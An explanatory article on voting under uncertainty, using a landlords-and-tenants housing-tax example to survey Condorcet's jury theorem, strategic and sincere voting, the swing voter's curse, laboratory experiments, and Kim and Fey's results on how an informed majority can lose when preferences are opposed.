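# When a Better-Informed Minority Misreports: Can a Large Majority Still Get the Decision It Would Want?

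## What does it mean for a group to decide well, and for a voter to misreport?

The theory of voting under uncertainty studies groups that must choose between options whose effects nobody can yet observe. Each member has a little evidence, and members may also want different things. The subject goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority of fallible voters reaches the right decision. Since the 1990s, economists, political scientists and computer scientists have treated such a vote as a game, in which people consider what others know and want when choosing their ballots. In such a game, a voter who knows more than the others may have a reason to hide that knowledge.

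*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) uses the example of a community of landlords and tenants voting on whether to impose a housing tax. Landlords want higher rents and tenants want lower ones. If everybody knew what the tax would do to rents, each resident would vote for the option that suits them, the larger group would win an ordinary majority vote, and nobody could gain by voting differently. But nobody knows the effect before the tax is in force.

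The unknown effect is the *state*, and it takes one of two values.

| State | Effect of the tax | Landlords want to | Tenants want to |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Rents rise | Accept | Reject |
| L | Rents fall | Reject | Accept |

Each resident has a hunch about the state, based on public information and personal experience. The model represents this hunch as a private *signal*, either h or l. Signals are imperfect. For example, a resident might receive h with probability 0.9 if the state is H and 0.4 if the state is L. The difference, 0.5, is the *signal gap*, written Δ. Signals would be useless if the gap were zero, while each resident could infer the state from their own signal if it were one. In the basic model, all residents have equally good signals, and they all know these probabilities and how likely each state was to begin with. A better-informed minority is then a group whose signals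 have a larger gap than everyone else's. Landlords might be such a group if they follow the rental market closely.

Landlords and tenants have *opposed preferences* because in each state, one group wants to accept and the other wants to reject. A *partisan* wants the same option in both states, like a resident who objects to any new tax. If tenants make up 60 percent of the community, the *majority share* α is 0.6. The *informed majority decision* is the option more than half of the residents would prefer if they all knew the state, which here means accepting in L and rejecting in H. A vote achieves *information aggregation* if the probability that it yields this decision approaches one as the electorate grows.

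The informed majority decision is a narrow standard for deciding well. It ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose, so a bare majority that cares slightly prevails over a large minority that cares a great deal. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, instead use the sum of the members' expected benefits, but their committee members all agree on the right decision in each state, which landlords and tenants never do. For a divided community, the informed majority decision has the advantage of being well defined before anyone votes, because it depends only on the state and on who lives there.

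### Why numbers can make up for weak evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns the easier case, in which one option is right for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states its two premises: each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the right option, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. It follows that as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority's chance of being right increases and approaches one.

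If three voters are each right 80 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 0.384, so the majority is right with probability 0.896. Less accurate voters need a larger group to do as well. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.648 in a group of three, about 0.75 in a group of 11, and about 0.98 in a group of 101. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a big enough electorate settles near 60 percent, safely above half.

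To apply the theorem to signals, we have to assume *informative voting*, meaning that everyone votes for the option their own signal favours. Signals must also be right more than half the time in each state, which a positive signal gap does not guarantee. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a vote on a stricter COVID-19 policy after a week in which cases have jumped. Voters receive a "high risk" signal with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. Under simple majority rule, informative voters would adopt the stricter policy in both cases, and adding voters would make the mistake in the low-risk case more certain.

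The signals are still informative, because 80 percent of voters get a "high risk" signal if the risk is high and 60 percent do if it is low. Suppose that voters with a "low risk" signal always vote against the policy, and those with a "high risk" signal vote for it with probability five in seven. Support is then about 57 percent if the risk is high and 43 percent if it is low, so a large electorate decides correctly in both cases. This requires some voters to vote against their own signal, which shows that misreporting can benefit everyone.

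Independence is the less plausible of Condorcet's two premises. Voters read the same reports and listen to the same witnesses, so a misleading report misleads many of them together. Secret ballots do not help, because the shared source has influenced voters before they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the infallible crowd as an untenable ideal. In the version of the theorem it prefers, a very large group is about as reliable as its shared evidence. Deng and colleagues, like most theorists in this field, assume that signals are independent given the state, and their proofs that a vote succeeds with probability approaching one depend on that assumption.

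### When a voter should set aside their own signal

Condorcet assumed that people vote on their own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that rational voters in general would not do so, even if they all want the same thing.

The housing tax shows why, with the signals given above (h with probability 0.9 in H and 0.4 in L). Suppose there are many residents and all of them are landlords, so they have no conflict of interest. If they vote informatively, about 90 percent accept in H and 40 percent in L. The tax passes when it raises rents and fails when it lowers them, which is what every resident wants.

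Consider one landlord who expects all the others to vote this way. Her vote changes the result only if she is *pivotal*, meaning the other votes split evenly, so she should vote as if they had. An even split is much closer to the 40 to 60 she would expect in L than to the 90 to 10 she would expect in H, so it is strong evidence for L. She therefore does best to vote for rejection whatever her own signal.

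The effect can appear with only three residents. Suppose the two states are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A landlord with signal h imagines that one of her two neighbours has h and the other has l. Two signals of h and one of l, in a given order, have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 in state H and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 in state L. State L is more likely, so she should reject. If she has ten neighbours, five with h and five with l, the odds in favour of L are about 60 to 1, even counting her own h.

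If everybody reasoned like this, everybody would reject, and the vote count would contain no evidence. The reasoning would then no longer hold, because it assumed that the others were voting on their signals.

Two notions of honest voting are conflated in this debate. *Informative voting* means following one's signal. *Sincere voting* means choosing the option one would pick if deciding alone, using only one's own signal. A sincere vote can go against the signal. For example, a juror may think guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand, receive a signal of guilt that is right 60 percent of the time, and consider convicting the innocent twice as bad as acquitting the guilty. Deciding alone, this juror should acquit, because the expected loss from convicting is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 from acquitting.

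Laslier and Weibull studied committees in which the two notions coincide, and showed how widely the result of Austen-Smith and Banks applies. If the signals are exactly as accurate in one state as in the other, a tie among the other voters gives no information about the state, and sincere voting remains stable under simple majority rule. If the accuracies differ even slightly, sincere voting is never stable in committees above a certain size. In the housing example, the signal is right 90 percent of the time in H and 60 percent in L, so sincere voting is unstable once the committee is large enough.

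How much this matters in practice is open to doubt. People may not reason about hypothetical ties, and those who could may prefer to vote as they believe. In a large electorate, even a very small preference for voting sincerely is enough to make people do so, because each vote is so unlikely to be pivotal. Laslier and Weibull prove that however weakly members dislike voting against their own beliefs, sincere voting becomes the only equilibrium once the committee is large enough. The pivotal argument is therefore more convincing for a committee of nine than for a national referendum.

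### Deviations by one voter and by many

The landlords' vote is unstable because it is not a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no single voter gains by changing strategy alone. This test gives odd results in large elections. It rules out informative voting, although the outcome is nearly perfect for everyone. But it is an equilibrium for everyone to accept the tax regardless of their signals, because one dissenting ballot would change nothing and so nobody has a reason to dissent, even though the whole community will regret the tax in state L.

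In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of voters, of any size, can jointly change strategy in a way that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. Universal acceptance is not a strong equilibrium, since all the landlords together would gain by switching to informative voting. For large electorates, theorists use an approximate version that ignores gains below a small threshold, which shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Informative voting is a strong equilibrium in this approximate sense, because the right option already wins almost always and there is almost nothing left for any group to gain.

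The lone landlord still has a reason to deviate, but it is now tiny. In state L, 100 informative neighbours split evenly about one time in a hundred, while 1,000 do so about three times in a hundred billion.

Han and colleagues give a small case in which the two tests give different results for another reason. One of three voters always wants to accept, another always wants to reject, and the third wants whatever suits the state. If the two partisans vote their wishes and the third voter follows her signal, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If the states are equally likely and each signal is right 80 percent of the time, the decision suits the state with probability 0.8. That would rise to 0.896 if all three followed their signals, and each partisan would still get their way half the time. Because the third voter would gain and the partisans would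 lose nothing, the original arrangement is not a strong equilibrium.

The strong test is preferable when many people vote because one ballot hardly ever matters, so a test that considers only single ballots rules out very little of importance. People with a common interest can also organise, as landlords may through an association. But the strong test is demanding, because it supposes that any group, however large, could agree on a plan. In Han and colleagues' model, groups make these plans before the signals arrive, so members don't have to pool their evidence afterwards.

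Han and colleagues prove that when no two voters have opposed preferences and neither camp of partisans is large enough to decide the vote by itself, the strong equilibria are, in the limit, exactly the voting patterns that deliver the informed majority decision. This equivalence no longer holds when some voters have opposed preferences, as landlords and tenants do. Deng and colleagues find that under majority rule, a strong equilibrium then exists only if the majority exceeds a certain share, so a bare majority may not be enough.

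### Which acts count as misreporting

Consider a landlord with signal h in a community where most residents are tenants. She can vote to accept the tax because she expects it to raise rents. She can vote to reject it despite her signal, because she has thought about when her vote would change the outcome. If a neighbour asks her before the vote what she has heard, she can also answer that rents will fall. Tenants who believe her will vote for the tax, and she will get higher rents.

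Only the false answer is a lie. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false. Deception means leaving an audience with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. People can deceive without lying, by a true but selective remark or by an action. They can also lie without deceiving anyone, if nobody listens or everybody sees through the lie.

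A ballot marked "accept" has no agreed meaning as a report of evidence, since a landlord who holds h and a tenant who holds l may both cast it in good faith. Deng and colleagues likewise observe that it is unclear what a truthful vote would be. A ballot alone therefore cannot be a lie about the state, but other people can misread it. If the count of a trial vote is announced before the binding vote, tenants may take each "reject" as a sign of what the voter believes about rents, and a landlord can vote with that in mind.

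A misreport is a vote, poll answer or statement chosen to mislead the group about the sender's evidence or interests. The landlord's false answer to her neighbour is a misreport, but her vote for her own informed interest is not, even if the tenants dislike it. Her tactical vote against her signal is a misreport only if others treat ballots as evidence and she casts hers to make them draw the wrong conclusion.

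*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) defends tactical voting against the charge of dishonesty. Some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election because they thought Nader could not win. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation, because these voters wanted Gore to win, given who could. Manipulation is insincere when someone votes for one option in order to help another. With two options and a single majority vote, a ballot for one can never help the other, so on their definition all tactical voting is sincere. But their argument takes each voter's ranking of the options as given. When rankings depend on an unknown state, and others look to early votes for clues about it, a voter can mislead them without being insincere in this sense.

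Whether a misreport succeeds depends on what the audience knows about its source. Sobel points out that information can still get through when everyone fully anticipates the lies. If tenants know that a speaker is a landlord, they can discount the claim that rents will fall. In the housing-tax model, each resident's type is private, so a tenant cannot be sure whether the claim comes from a landlord or another tenant.

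## Why can a large electorate decide well when few voters are informed?

Suppose only landlords care about rents, and only a few of them follow the market closely enough to know what the tax would do. These few want what the other landlords want, so the others would gladly let them decide. But in a majority vote everybody has one ballot, so the uninformed landlords could easily outvote the informed ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) showed in *The Swing Voter's Curse* how uninformed voters can prevent this without learning anything themselves.

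They started from a puzzle about abstention. In the Illinois elections of 1994, about 3.1 million of the 6.1 million registered voters voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Roughly a million people already in the voting booth left the amendment blank. The trouble of getting to the polls can't explain this, and neither can fatigue, because constitutional proposals come first on the Illinois ballot.

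### Why an uninformed voter may prefer to abstain

Feddersen and Pesendorfer begin with an example that can be adapted to the tax. At least one landlord knows the state, but nobody knows how many do. The others think rents will probably fall and put the probability of L at 0.9.

On those odds, an uninformed landlord would vote to reject. If all the uninformed landlords do so, the vote can be close only if informed landlords have voted to accept, which they do only in H. An uninformed landlord's vote therefore matters only when rejecting is the wrong choice, so she should vote to accept. But if all the uninformed landlords voted to accept, the same reasoning would lead her to reject.

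She can avoid this by abstaining, which is better than voting even on a hunch that is right nine times out of ten. Suppose there is exactly one informed landlord and the other uninformed landlords abstain. If she abstains too, the group is certain to choose correctly. If she follows her hunch and votes to reject, the group is right in L, but in H her vote ties with the informed landlord's and a coin decides, so the group is right with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. If she votes to accept, that probability is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55.

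Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the *swing voter's curse*, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder for an oil lease tends to be the one who overestimated the oil. They prove that an uninformed voter who sees no advantage in voting for one option over the other does strictly better by abstaining, even if voting is free. Informed votes push the right option ahead, so the wrong option is more likely to be one vote behind, and an uninformed vote is more likely to rescue it than to rescue the right one. Bahar Leventoglu later found an error in the published proof, and Fey and Kim (2000) supplied a correct one in a comment on *The Swing Voter's Curse*. The error did not affect the paper's other results.

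### Why some uninformed voters cancel out partisans

Abstention is not enough when the electorate includes partisans. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model has partisans on both sides and *independents*, who all want the option that suits the state of the world. Each independent has some chance, possibly small, of knowing that state for certain. Partisans and informed independents have an obvious best vote, so only uninformed independents have a difficult choice.

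In the paper's example, 36 percent of the electorate are partisans of one option, 28 percent are partisans of the other, and 36 percent are independents, a tenth of whom are informed. In the tax case, suppose the larger partisan group always votes to reject. The landlords are the independents, so informed landlords make up 3.6 percent of the community and uninformed landlords 32.4 percent. The result, shown here as expected votes per 100 residents, depends on what the uninformed landlords do.

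| Uninformed landlords | Accept–reject in H | Accept–reject in L | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abstain | 31.6–36.0 | 28.0–39.6 | Tax fails in both states |
| All reject | 31.6–68.4 | 28.0–72.0 | Tax fails in both states |
| All accept | 64.0–36.0 | 60.4–39.6 | Tax passes in both states |
| A quarter accept, the rest abstain | 39.6–36.0 | 36.0–39.6 | Right in both states |

The last pattern works because the uninformed landlords give the weaker partisan camp eight votes per 100 residents, which is exactly how far it trails the stronger camp. The two sides then cancel out, and the informed 3.6 percent decide the outcome. About 24 percent of the community abstains, and the winner leads by about 5 percent of the votes cast.

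This pattern is also the only stable one of the four. If all the uninformed landlords abstained, the race would be closer in H, where the tax trails by 4.4 points, than in L, where it trails by 11.6. In a large electorate, a tie would almost certainly mean that the state was H, so each of them would want to accept. If they all accepted, the race would be closer in L and each would want to reject. Some can vote while others abstain only when the race is equally close in both states. In large electorates, their initial opinion about the state hardly affects their choice. They may think that rents will probably fall and still vote for the tax, to offset neighbours who would oppose it regardless.

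If the uninformed independents are too few to cancel the partisan lead, they all vote for the trailing side. Informed voters can still tip the result as long as informed and uninformed independents together outnumber that lead. Under this condition, Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that the election aggregates information for any positive share of informed voters.

When a smaller share of voters is informed, the electorate must be larger to decide equally well. If the landlords vote in the proportions of the last row, the right option wins about 66 percent of the time with 100 residents, 90 percent with 1,000, and nearly always with 10,000. If only one landlord in a hundred were informed, it would take about 100,000 residents to reach 90 percent.

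The arrangement also leaves little room for error. The cancelling votes must number more than 4.4 but less than 11.6 per 100 residents, because otherwise the informed landlords cannot make up the difference. This means that between about 14 and 36 percent of the uninformed landlords must vote for the tax. To stay within that range, the uninformed landlords need a good estimate of how many partisans there are on each side. If the opponents' lead might be either zero or 16 points, no fixed number of cancelling votes works in both cases.

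### Noisy signals and different tastes

Real electorates rarely consist only of fully informed and wholly uninformed voters, and even people who respond to the same facts may want different things. *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections With Private Information* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1997) models an election in which every voter receives a noisy signal and preferences vary. As the electorate grows, the fraction of voters whose vote depends on their own signal falls to zero, yet the election still picks the option that would have won if all the private information had been public. This is possible because the number of these voters can grow even as their share of the electorate shrinks.

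A weak signal matters to landlords who are nearly undecided after considering what a close vote would imply. It is of no use to a landlord who would accept the tax for almost any rise in rents, or one who would refuse it unless rents doubled. The vote share also ends up very close to whatever threshold the rules set, so a narrow result does not mean that the evidence was weak.

The theorem depends on all voters' preferences shifting in the same direction as the state changes. Suppose the state is the change in rents. One landlord might want the tax if rents rise by at least 2 percent, and another only if they rise by at least 5 percent. They disagree if the rise is 3 percent, but a larger rise makes both of them more favourable to the tax. Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, call such preferences congruent. Tenants violate this condition because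 a larger rise makes them less favourable. When preferences are opposed in this way, even a very large electorate may choose what the minority wants.

The theorem also assumes that voters know how preferences are distributed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that when this distribution is uncertain, elections generally fail to match the fully informed result. A close vote might then reflect an unexpected number of stubborn opponents rather than information about rents, so voters learn less about the state by imagining that they are pivotal. The landlords faced this difficulty when they could not tell whether the partisan lead was zero or 16 points.

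### Why moderately informed people keep voting

*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) shows that non-experts may do well to vote even in a very large electorate, although the swing voter's curse might seem to imply that they should abstain. This can hold even for an ordinary citizen in a country of millions, who can be sure that many people know more than she does. In the paper's model, everyone shares the same goal and has some opinion about how to reach it. Expertise, the probability that the opinion is right, varies continuously from one half to one. Each citizen knows her own expertise and may abstain. In simple examples, turnout stays at around 50 to 60 percent however large the electorate becomes.

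If citizens' expertise, meaning their chance of being right, is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, then in equilibrium in a large electorate only those above about 71 percent vote. These voters are right about 85 percent of the time, so correct votes outnumber mistaken ones by about 5.8 to 1. From this ratio, theory gives the relative chances of a tie, a one-vote lead and a one-vote deficit, which make a mistaken ballot √5.8, or about 2.4, times as likely to change the result as a correct one. Voting is therefore worthwhile for anyone whose odds of being right are better than 2.4 to 1, or an expertise of about 71 percent.

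The penalty for a mistaken vote settles at this level rather than continuing to rise as more people join. According to McMurray, this is because the difference between a tie and a lead of one or two votes means less and less as the electorate grows. In this example, about 59 percent of citizens vote, including some whose expertise is below the average of 75 percent.

The votes of moderately informed people also improve the decision. McMurray proves that equilibrium turnout is the best possible level, so discouraging these people from voting or making everybody vote would make the decision worse. Discouraging them would lose evidence that, added up, can outweigh that of a few experts. Compulsory voting would give the weakest opinions the same weight as the strongest, whereas voluntary abstention lets people signal how much they know.

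McMurray acknowledges that policies affect people differently, and that his results hold only if citizens value one another's expertise. He thinks they often do, because almost everybody wants peace, economic stability and less crime. He adds that people who campaign or publish research must expect others to agree with them once informed. His argument is persuasive for many questions of national policy, but less so when a policy mainly moves money between groups such as landlords and tenants.

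### Organised groups with partly shared interests

Feddersen and Pesendorfer, and McMurray, consider voters who choose their strategies individually. The favourable result for groups that plan together comes from Han and colleagues, who find that strong equilibria lead to the informed majority decision when preferences are not opposed. They also prove that an approximate strong equilibrium always exists.

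They test a voting pattern by its expected vote shares, which must put the right option on the winning side of the threshold in both states. In the full version of their COVID-19 example, the policy needs 60 percent of the votes. Twenty percent of voters always accept it, 30 percent always reject it, and the other half want it only if the risk is high. As before, 80 percent of voters receive a "high risk" signal if the risk is high, and 60 percent do if it is low.

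If the undecided half follow their signals, expected support is 60 percent when the risk is high, exactly on the threshold, so the policy would often fail when it should pass. If those with a "low risk" signal also accept a quarter of the time, support is 62.5 percent when the risk is high and 55 percent when it is low, and a large electorate decides correctly in both cases.

No group can do much to upset this result. The partisans already vote as they wish, and the two camps want opposite things. The undecided voters nearly always get what they want, so they have no reason to help change the outcome. If a pattern of voting doesn't produce this result, some group can gain by correcting it, and can do so because the undecided voters share an interest. The model doesn't directly cover a well-informed elite, because it assumes that everyone's signal is equally accurate.

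A large electorate can decide well under a wide range of voting thresholds, but unanimity causes problems. The survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives an example with three jurors whose signals are right 80 percent of the time and who want to convict only if they are at least 70 percent sure of guilt. Under unanimity, a juror with a signal of innocence can affect the verdict only if the other two vote to convict. If those two are following their signals, two of the three signals point to guilt, which makes guilt 80 percent likely, so the third juror should vote to convict too. Because jurors adjust to the rule in this way, the risk of convicting an innocent defendant never disappears, even in a very large jury.

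### Do people vote this way?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory requires sophisticated reasoning from uninformed voters. A simpler explanation for why they abstain is that people may enjoy voting more when they feel sure of their choice. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. Princeton students voted in groups of seven on which of two jars a die roll had selected. Each jar held six white balls and two coloured ones, red in jar 1 and yellow in jar 2, and each student privately drew one ball. A coloured ball revealed the jar and a white ball gave no information, so each student had a one-in-four chance of being informed. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority chose correctly and 5 cents if it did not, whether or not they had voted.

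In some rounds, a computer played the partisans by adding two or four votes for jar 1. A student who votes only when confident should ignore these votes, while one who reasons as Feddersen and Pesendorfer suggest should start voting for jar 2 to cancel them. When the two jars were equally likely, students with a white ball behaved as follows.

| Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstained | Voted for jar 2 | Predicted vote for jar 2 |
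|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| 4 | 19% | 77% | 76% |

Informed students always voted for the jar they knew to be right. In other sessions, jar 1 had a five in nine chance of being the right one. The simpler explanation did better there when the computer cast no votes, because 20 percent of the uninformed students voted for jar 1. But when the computer cast four votes for jar 1, only 4 percent of them voted for it, and 58 percent voted for jar 2 even though they had reason to think it was less likely to be right. The theory predicted that 73 percent would vote for jar 2, so the uninformed students only partly offset the computer's votes.

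The same researchers repeated the experiment at New York University with 17 or 21 students per group and up to 12 computer votes. In *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2007) report that 83 to 88 percent of uninformed students abstained when there were no computer votes. With 12 computer votes, 48 to 76 percent voted to cancel them, but 10 to 21 percent voted for the same jar as the computer, which nobody should do according to the theory.

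Such mistakes matter because cancellation leaves little margin for error. According to the corrected version of the study, *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), groups without partisans decided well, but as the partisan imbalance grew, decisions worsened by significantly more than the theory predicted. The students also knew exactly how many partisan votes to expect, which voters outside a laboratory seldom know. They may also have been unusually good at this kind of reasoning. McMurray cites a 2011 experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which people failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting.

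### Uninformed animals and a stubborn minority

Uninformed individuals can also help a majority without reasoning about ties. *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues, 2011) simulated moving groups in which each animal balances its preferred direction against staying with its neighbours. A minority with a strong enough preference could lead the whole group its way, but adding animals with no preference tended to return control to the majority. The added animals followed whichever neighbours were most numerous, regardless of how strong those neighbours' preferences were, which amplified the majority's numerical advantage. The benefit faded when there were too many of them, because random movement began to outweigh everyone's preferences.

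The team found a similar effect in golden shiners, a small schooling fish. They trained a majority of the fish in each group to swim to a blue target and a minority to swim to a yellow one, a colour that naturally attracts the species. The minority usually prevailed when all the fish were trained, but adding untrained fish shifted the group's choice towards the majority's target.

The minority in these experiments resembles partisans with unusually strong feelings. It knows no more than the majority about which target is better, and it does not change its behaviour to mislead anyone. The untrained fish could therefore follow the crowd safely, but a tenant who follows a crowd of well-informed landlords may end up with higher rents.

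## What happens when informed voters want opposite things?

An uninformed landlord can safely leave a decision to informed voters if they all want what she wants, but not if some of them are tenants who want the opposite. Kim and Fey (2007) added voters with opposed preferences to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model and found that a large electorate may not decide as it would if everybody knew the state of the world. Almost two-thirds of the voters can end up on the losing side. This can happen without anyone lying, and the winners need not know more than the losers.

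### An electorate with two opposed groups

In Kim and Fey's model, *matchers* want the option that matches the state and *nonmatchers* want the other one. Each option also has partisans, who want it in either state. Matchers outnumber nonmatchers, so in the housing example the tenants can be the matchers, who want to reject the tax in H and accept it in L, and the landlords can be the nonmatchers. Suppose also that the residents who reject every tax outnumber those who accept every tax.

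Each voter, regardless of group, has the same chance q of learning the state for certain and otherwise learns nothing. Further problems arise when one side is better informed. Voters know the expected size of each group, choose their votes individually and may abstain.

Opposed preferences also occur outside disputes about money. Kim and Fey mention Adam Meirowitz's example of a party primary open to all voters. The party's own members vote for the most qualified candidate, while supporters of the rival party vote for the least qualified one. Learning that a candidate is competent therefore makes members more likely to vote for that candidate and the rival party's supporters less likely to.

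### Why uninformed tenants abstain and uninformed landlords vote

To see how opposed preferences among informed voters affect uninformed voters, suppose that two tenants and one landlord know the state and nobody else votes. The option that suits the tenants wins by one vote.

An uninformed tenant who thinks the two states equally likely is certain to get what she wants if she abstains. If she votes, she has an even chance of picking the wrong option and causing a tie, so her chance of getting what she wants drops to 75 percent. An uninformed landlord is certain to lose if he abstains. If he votes, he has an even chance of causing a tie, which gives him a 25 percent chance of getting what he wants.

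Kim and Fey prove a general version of this. Whenever an uninformed tenant sees no advantage in voting for one option over the other, she does strictly better by abstaining, so she still faces the swing voter's curse. An uninformed landlord in the same situation does strictly better by voting. This is because informed tenants outnumber informed landlords on average, so informed votes on balance push the tenants' preferred option ahead. That is the wrong option for landlords, so an extra vote from an uninformed landlord is more likely to help them than to harm them.

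The landlords' half of this result follows from the tenants' half, because any action that raises an uninformed tenant's expected benefit lowers an uninformed landlord's by the same amount.

### Four ways the vote can settle

As in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, uninformed voters in a large electorate vote as if they were in the state where the race is closer. They can be indifferent only if the race is equally close in both states. Tenants and landlords want opposite things in each state, so if the race is closer in one state than in the other, uninformed tenants and uninformed landlords vote in opposite ways.

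Kim and Fey use this to find every pattern that equilibria can approach as the electorate grows. The table gives these patterns for the housing tax. The "lead" is the share of residents who always reject minus the share who always accept.

| Pattern | Uninformed tenants | Uninformed landlords | When the pattern is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | Reject | Lead above (1 − q) × (tenants − landlords) |
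| B | Some accept, the rest abstain | Reject | Lead at most (1 − q) × (tenants − landlords) |
| C | Some reject, the rest abstain | Accept | Lead at most (1 − q) × landlords |
| D | Abstain | At least half accept, the rest reject | Lead at most (1 − q) × landlords |

In pattern A, the uninformed tenants are too few to offset both the uninformed landlords and the partisan lead. The race is closer in state L, where the informed tenants also accept, so everyone votes as if rents were going to fall. In the other three patterns, the uninformed votes cancel the partisan lead, so the informed voters decide the result. More of them are tenants than landlords, so the tenants get what they want in both states. Without landlords, C and D would be impossible, leaving only the two cases that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had already described.

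The tenants' success is a failure of information aggregation only if most voters disagree with them. In H, the tenants and the larger partisan camp both want to reject, so the majority gets its way. In L, the tenants want to accept, but the landlords and the larger partisan camp want to reject. The latter are in the majority if the partisan lead is larger than the tenants' numerical advantage over the landlords. Patterns C and D also require enough uninformed landlords to cancel the lead. Putting the two requirements together, an equilibrium that fails exists when

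tenants − landlords ≤ partisan lead ≤ (1 − q) × landlords.

Outside this range, every equilibrium aggregates information in a large electorate, so opposed preferences alone don't prevent aggregation in this model. If there were no partisans, or the two partisan camps were the same size, the tenants would be the majority in both states and would get the decision they want.

### How 64 percent of the voters can lose

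One of Kim and Fey's numerical examples has 35 percent matchers, 34 percent nonmatchers, 30 percent partisans of one option and 1 percent partisans of the other. A tenth of the voters are informed. In the housing case, 64 percent of residents want to reject the tax in state L, made up of the 34 percent who are landlords and the 30 percent who reject every tax. In state H, 65 percent do, so the informed majority decision is to reject the tax in either state.

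The partisan lead of 29 points is above the tenants' one-point advantage over the landlords and below the 30.6 percent of residents who are uninformed landlords, so pattern C is possible. To balance the votes, about 5 percent of the uninformed tenants must vote to reject while the rest abstain. The expected votes in L are then:

| Votes per 100 residents in L | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans | 1.0 | 30.0 |
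| Informed tenants | 3.5 | 0 |
| Informed landlords | 0 | 3.4 |
| Uninformed tenants | 0 | 1.6 |
| Uninformed landlords | 30.6 | 0 |
| Total | 35.1 | 35.0 |

In L, the tax passes with 50.07 percent of the votes cast, against the wishes of 64 percent of the residents. In H, the informed voters switch sides and the tax fails by the same margin. The landlords get the wrong result in both states. In L, the uninformed landlords cause it themselves, since the tax would have failed by 35 votes to 4.5 if none of them had voted.

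This gives no single landlord a reason to change their vote. In pattern C, uninformed tenants are indifferent between rejecting and abstaining, and would do worse by accepting. Landlords have the opposite interests, so each uninformed landlord does best by accepting, given how everyone else votes. None of these votes is a misreport, because nobody casts them to mislead anyone.

The same community has a much better equilibrium. In pattern A, uninformed tenants accept and uninformed landlords reject. The tax then loses by 64 to 36 in L and by 64.1 to 35.9 in H, as the majority wants. Since the race is very slightly closer in L, everyone in a large enough electorate still has reason to vote as if the state were L. The residents have the same interests and information as before, but they expect one another to vote differently.

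Pattern C might not last. The margin is only 0.1 votes per 100 residents. If people voted in exactly these proportions, the tax would pass in L about 55 percent of the time with 10,000 residents and about 88 percent of the time with a million. Even 55 percent is a poor result for a majority that should always win, but it is far from certain defeat. The pattern is also easy to upset. If one resident in a hundred who should have voted for the tax abstained instead, the race would become closer in L. Uninformed landlords would then want to reject the tax and uninformed tenants to accept it. If they all did, the community would move to pattern A.

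### The two-thirds limit and the value of more information

The losing majority in L consists of landlords and partisans who always reject. The winning minority consists of tenants and partisans who always accept. Tenants outnumber landlords, so the landlords alone are fewer than the winners. The rejecting partisans' lead over the accepting partisans must be small enough for uninformed landlords to cancel, so it is smaller than the number of tenants. The rejecting partisans alone are therefore also fewer than the winners. Together, the landlords and rejecting partisans are less than twice as numerous as the winners, so they make up less than two-thirds of the voters.

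In the example, the two parts are 34 and 30 percent and the winners are 36 percent. An example can approach the limit if all three shares are nearly equal, with hardly any partisans who always accept and very few informed voters.

Kim and Fey also show that the failure disappears once enough voters are informed. Every landlord who learns that the state is L votes to reject, so fewer landlords are left to cancel the partisan lead. Patterns C and D become impossible when q exceeds 1 − (partisan lead ÷ landlords). In the example, this threshold is about 15 percent (1 − 0.29/0.34), which is above the 10 percent who are informed.

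The other two examples in the paper have smaller partisan camps and need a far larger number of informed voters. In all three, 1 percent of residents always accept.

| Always reject | Tenants | Landlords | Residents who oppose the winning option in L | Informed share needed to prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 34% | 64% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 39% | 59% | 51% |
| 10% | 45% | 44% | 54% | 80% |

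Kim and Fey recommend informing voters and encouraging a competitive two-party system in which neither side has many more partisans than the other. Their own condition complicates the second recommendation. Reducing the partisan lead removes the problem only when the lead falls below the tenants' advantage over the landlords, which is one point in these examples. Until then, a smaller lead reduces the size of the majority that can lose, but it is also easier to cancel, so ruling out the bad equilibria takes more informed voters.

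### A general condition on how news changes votes

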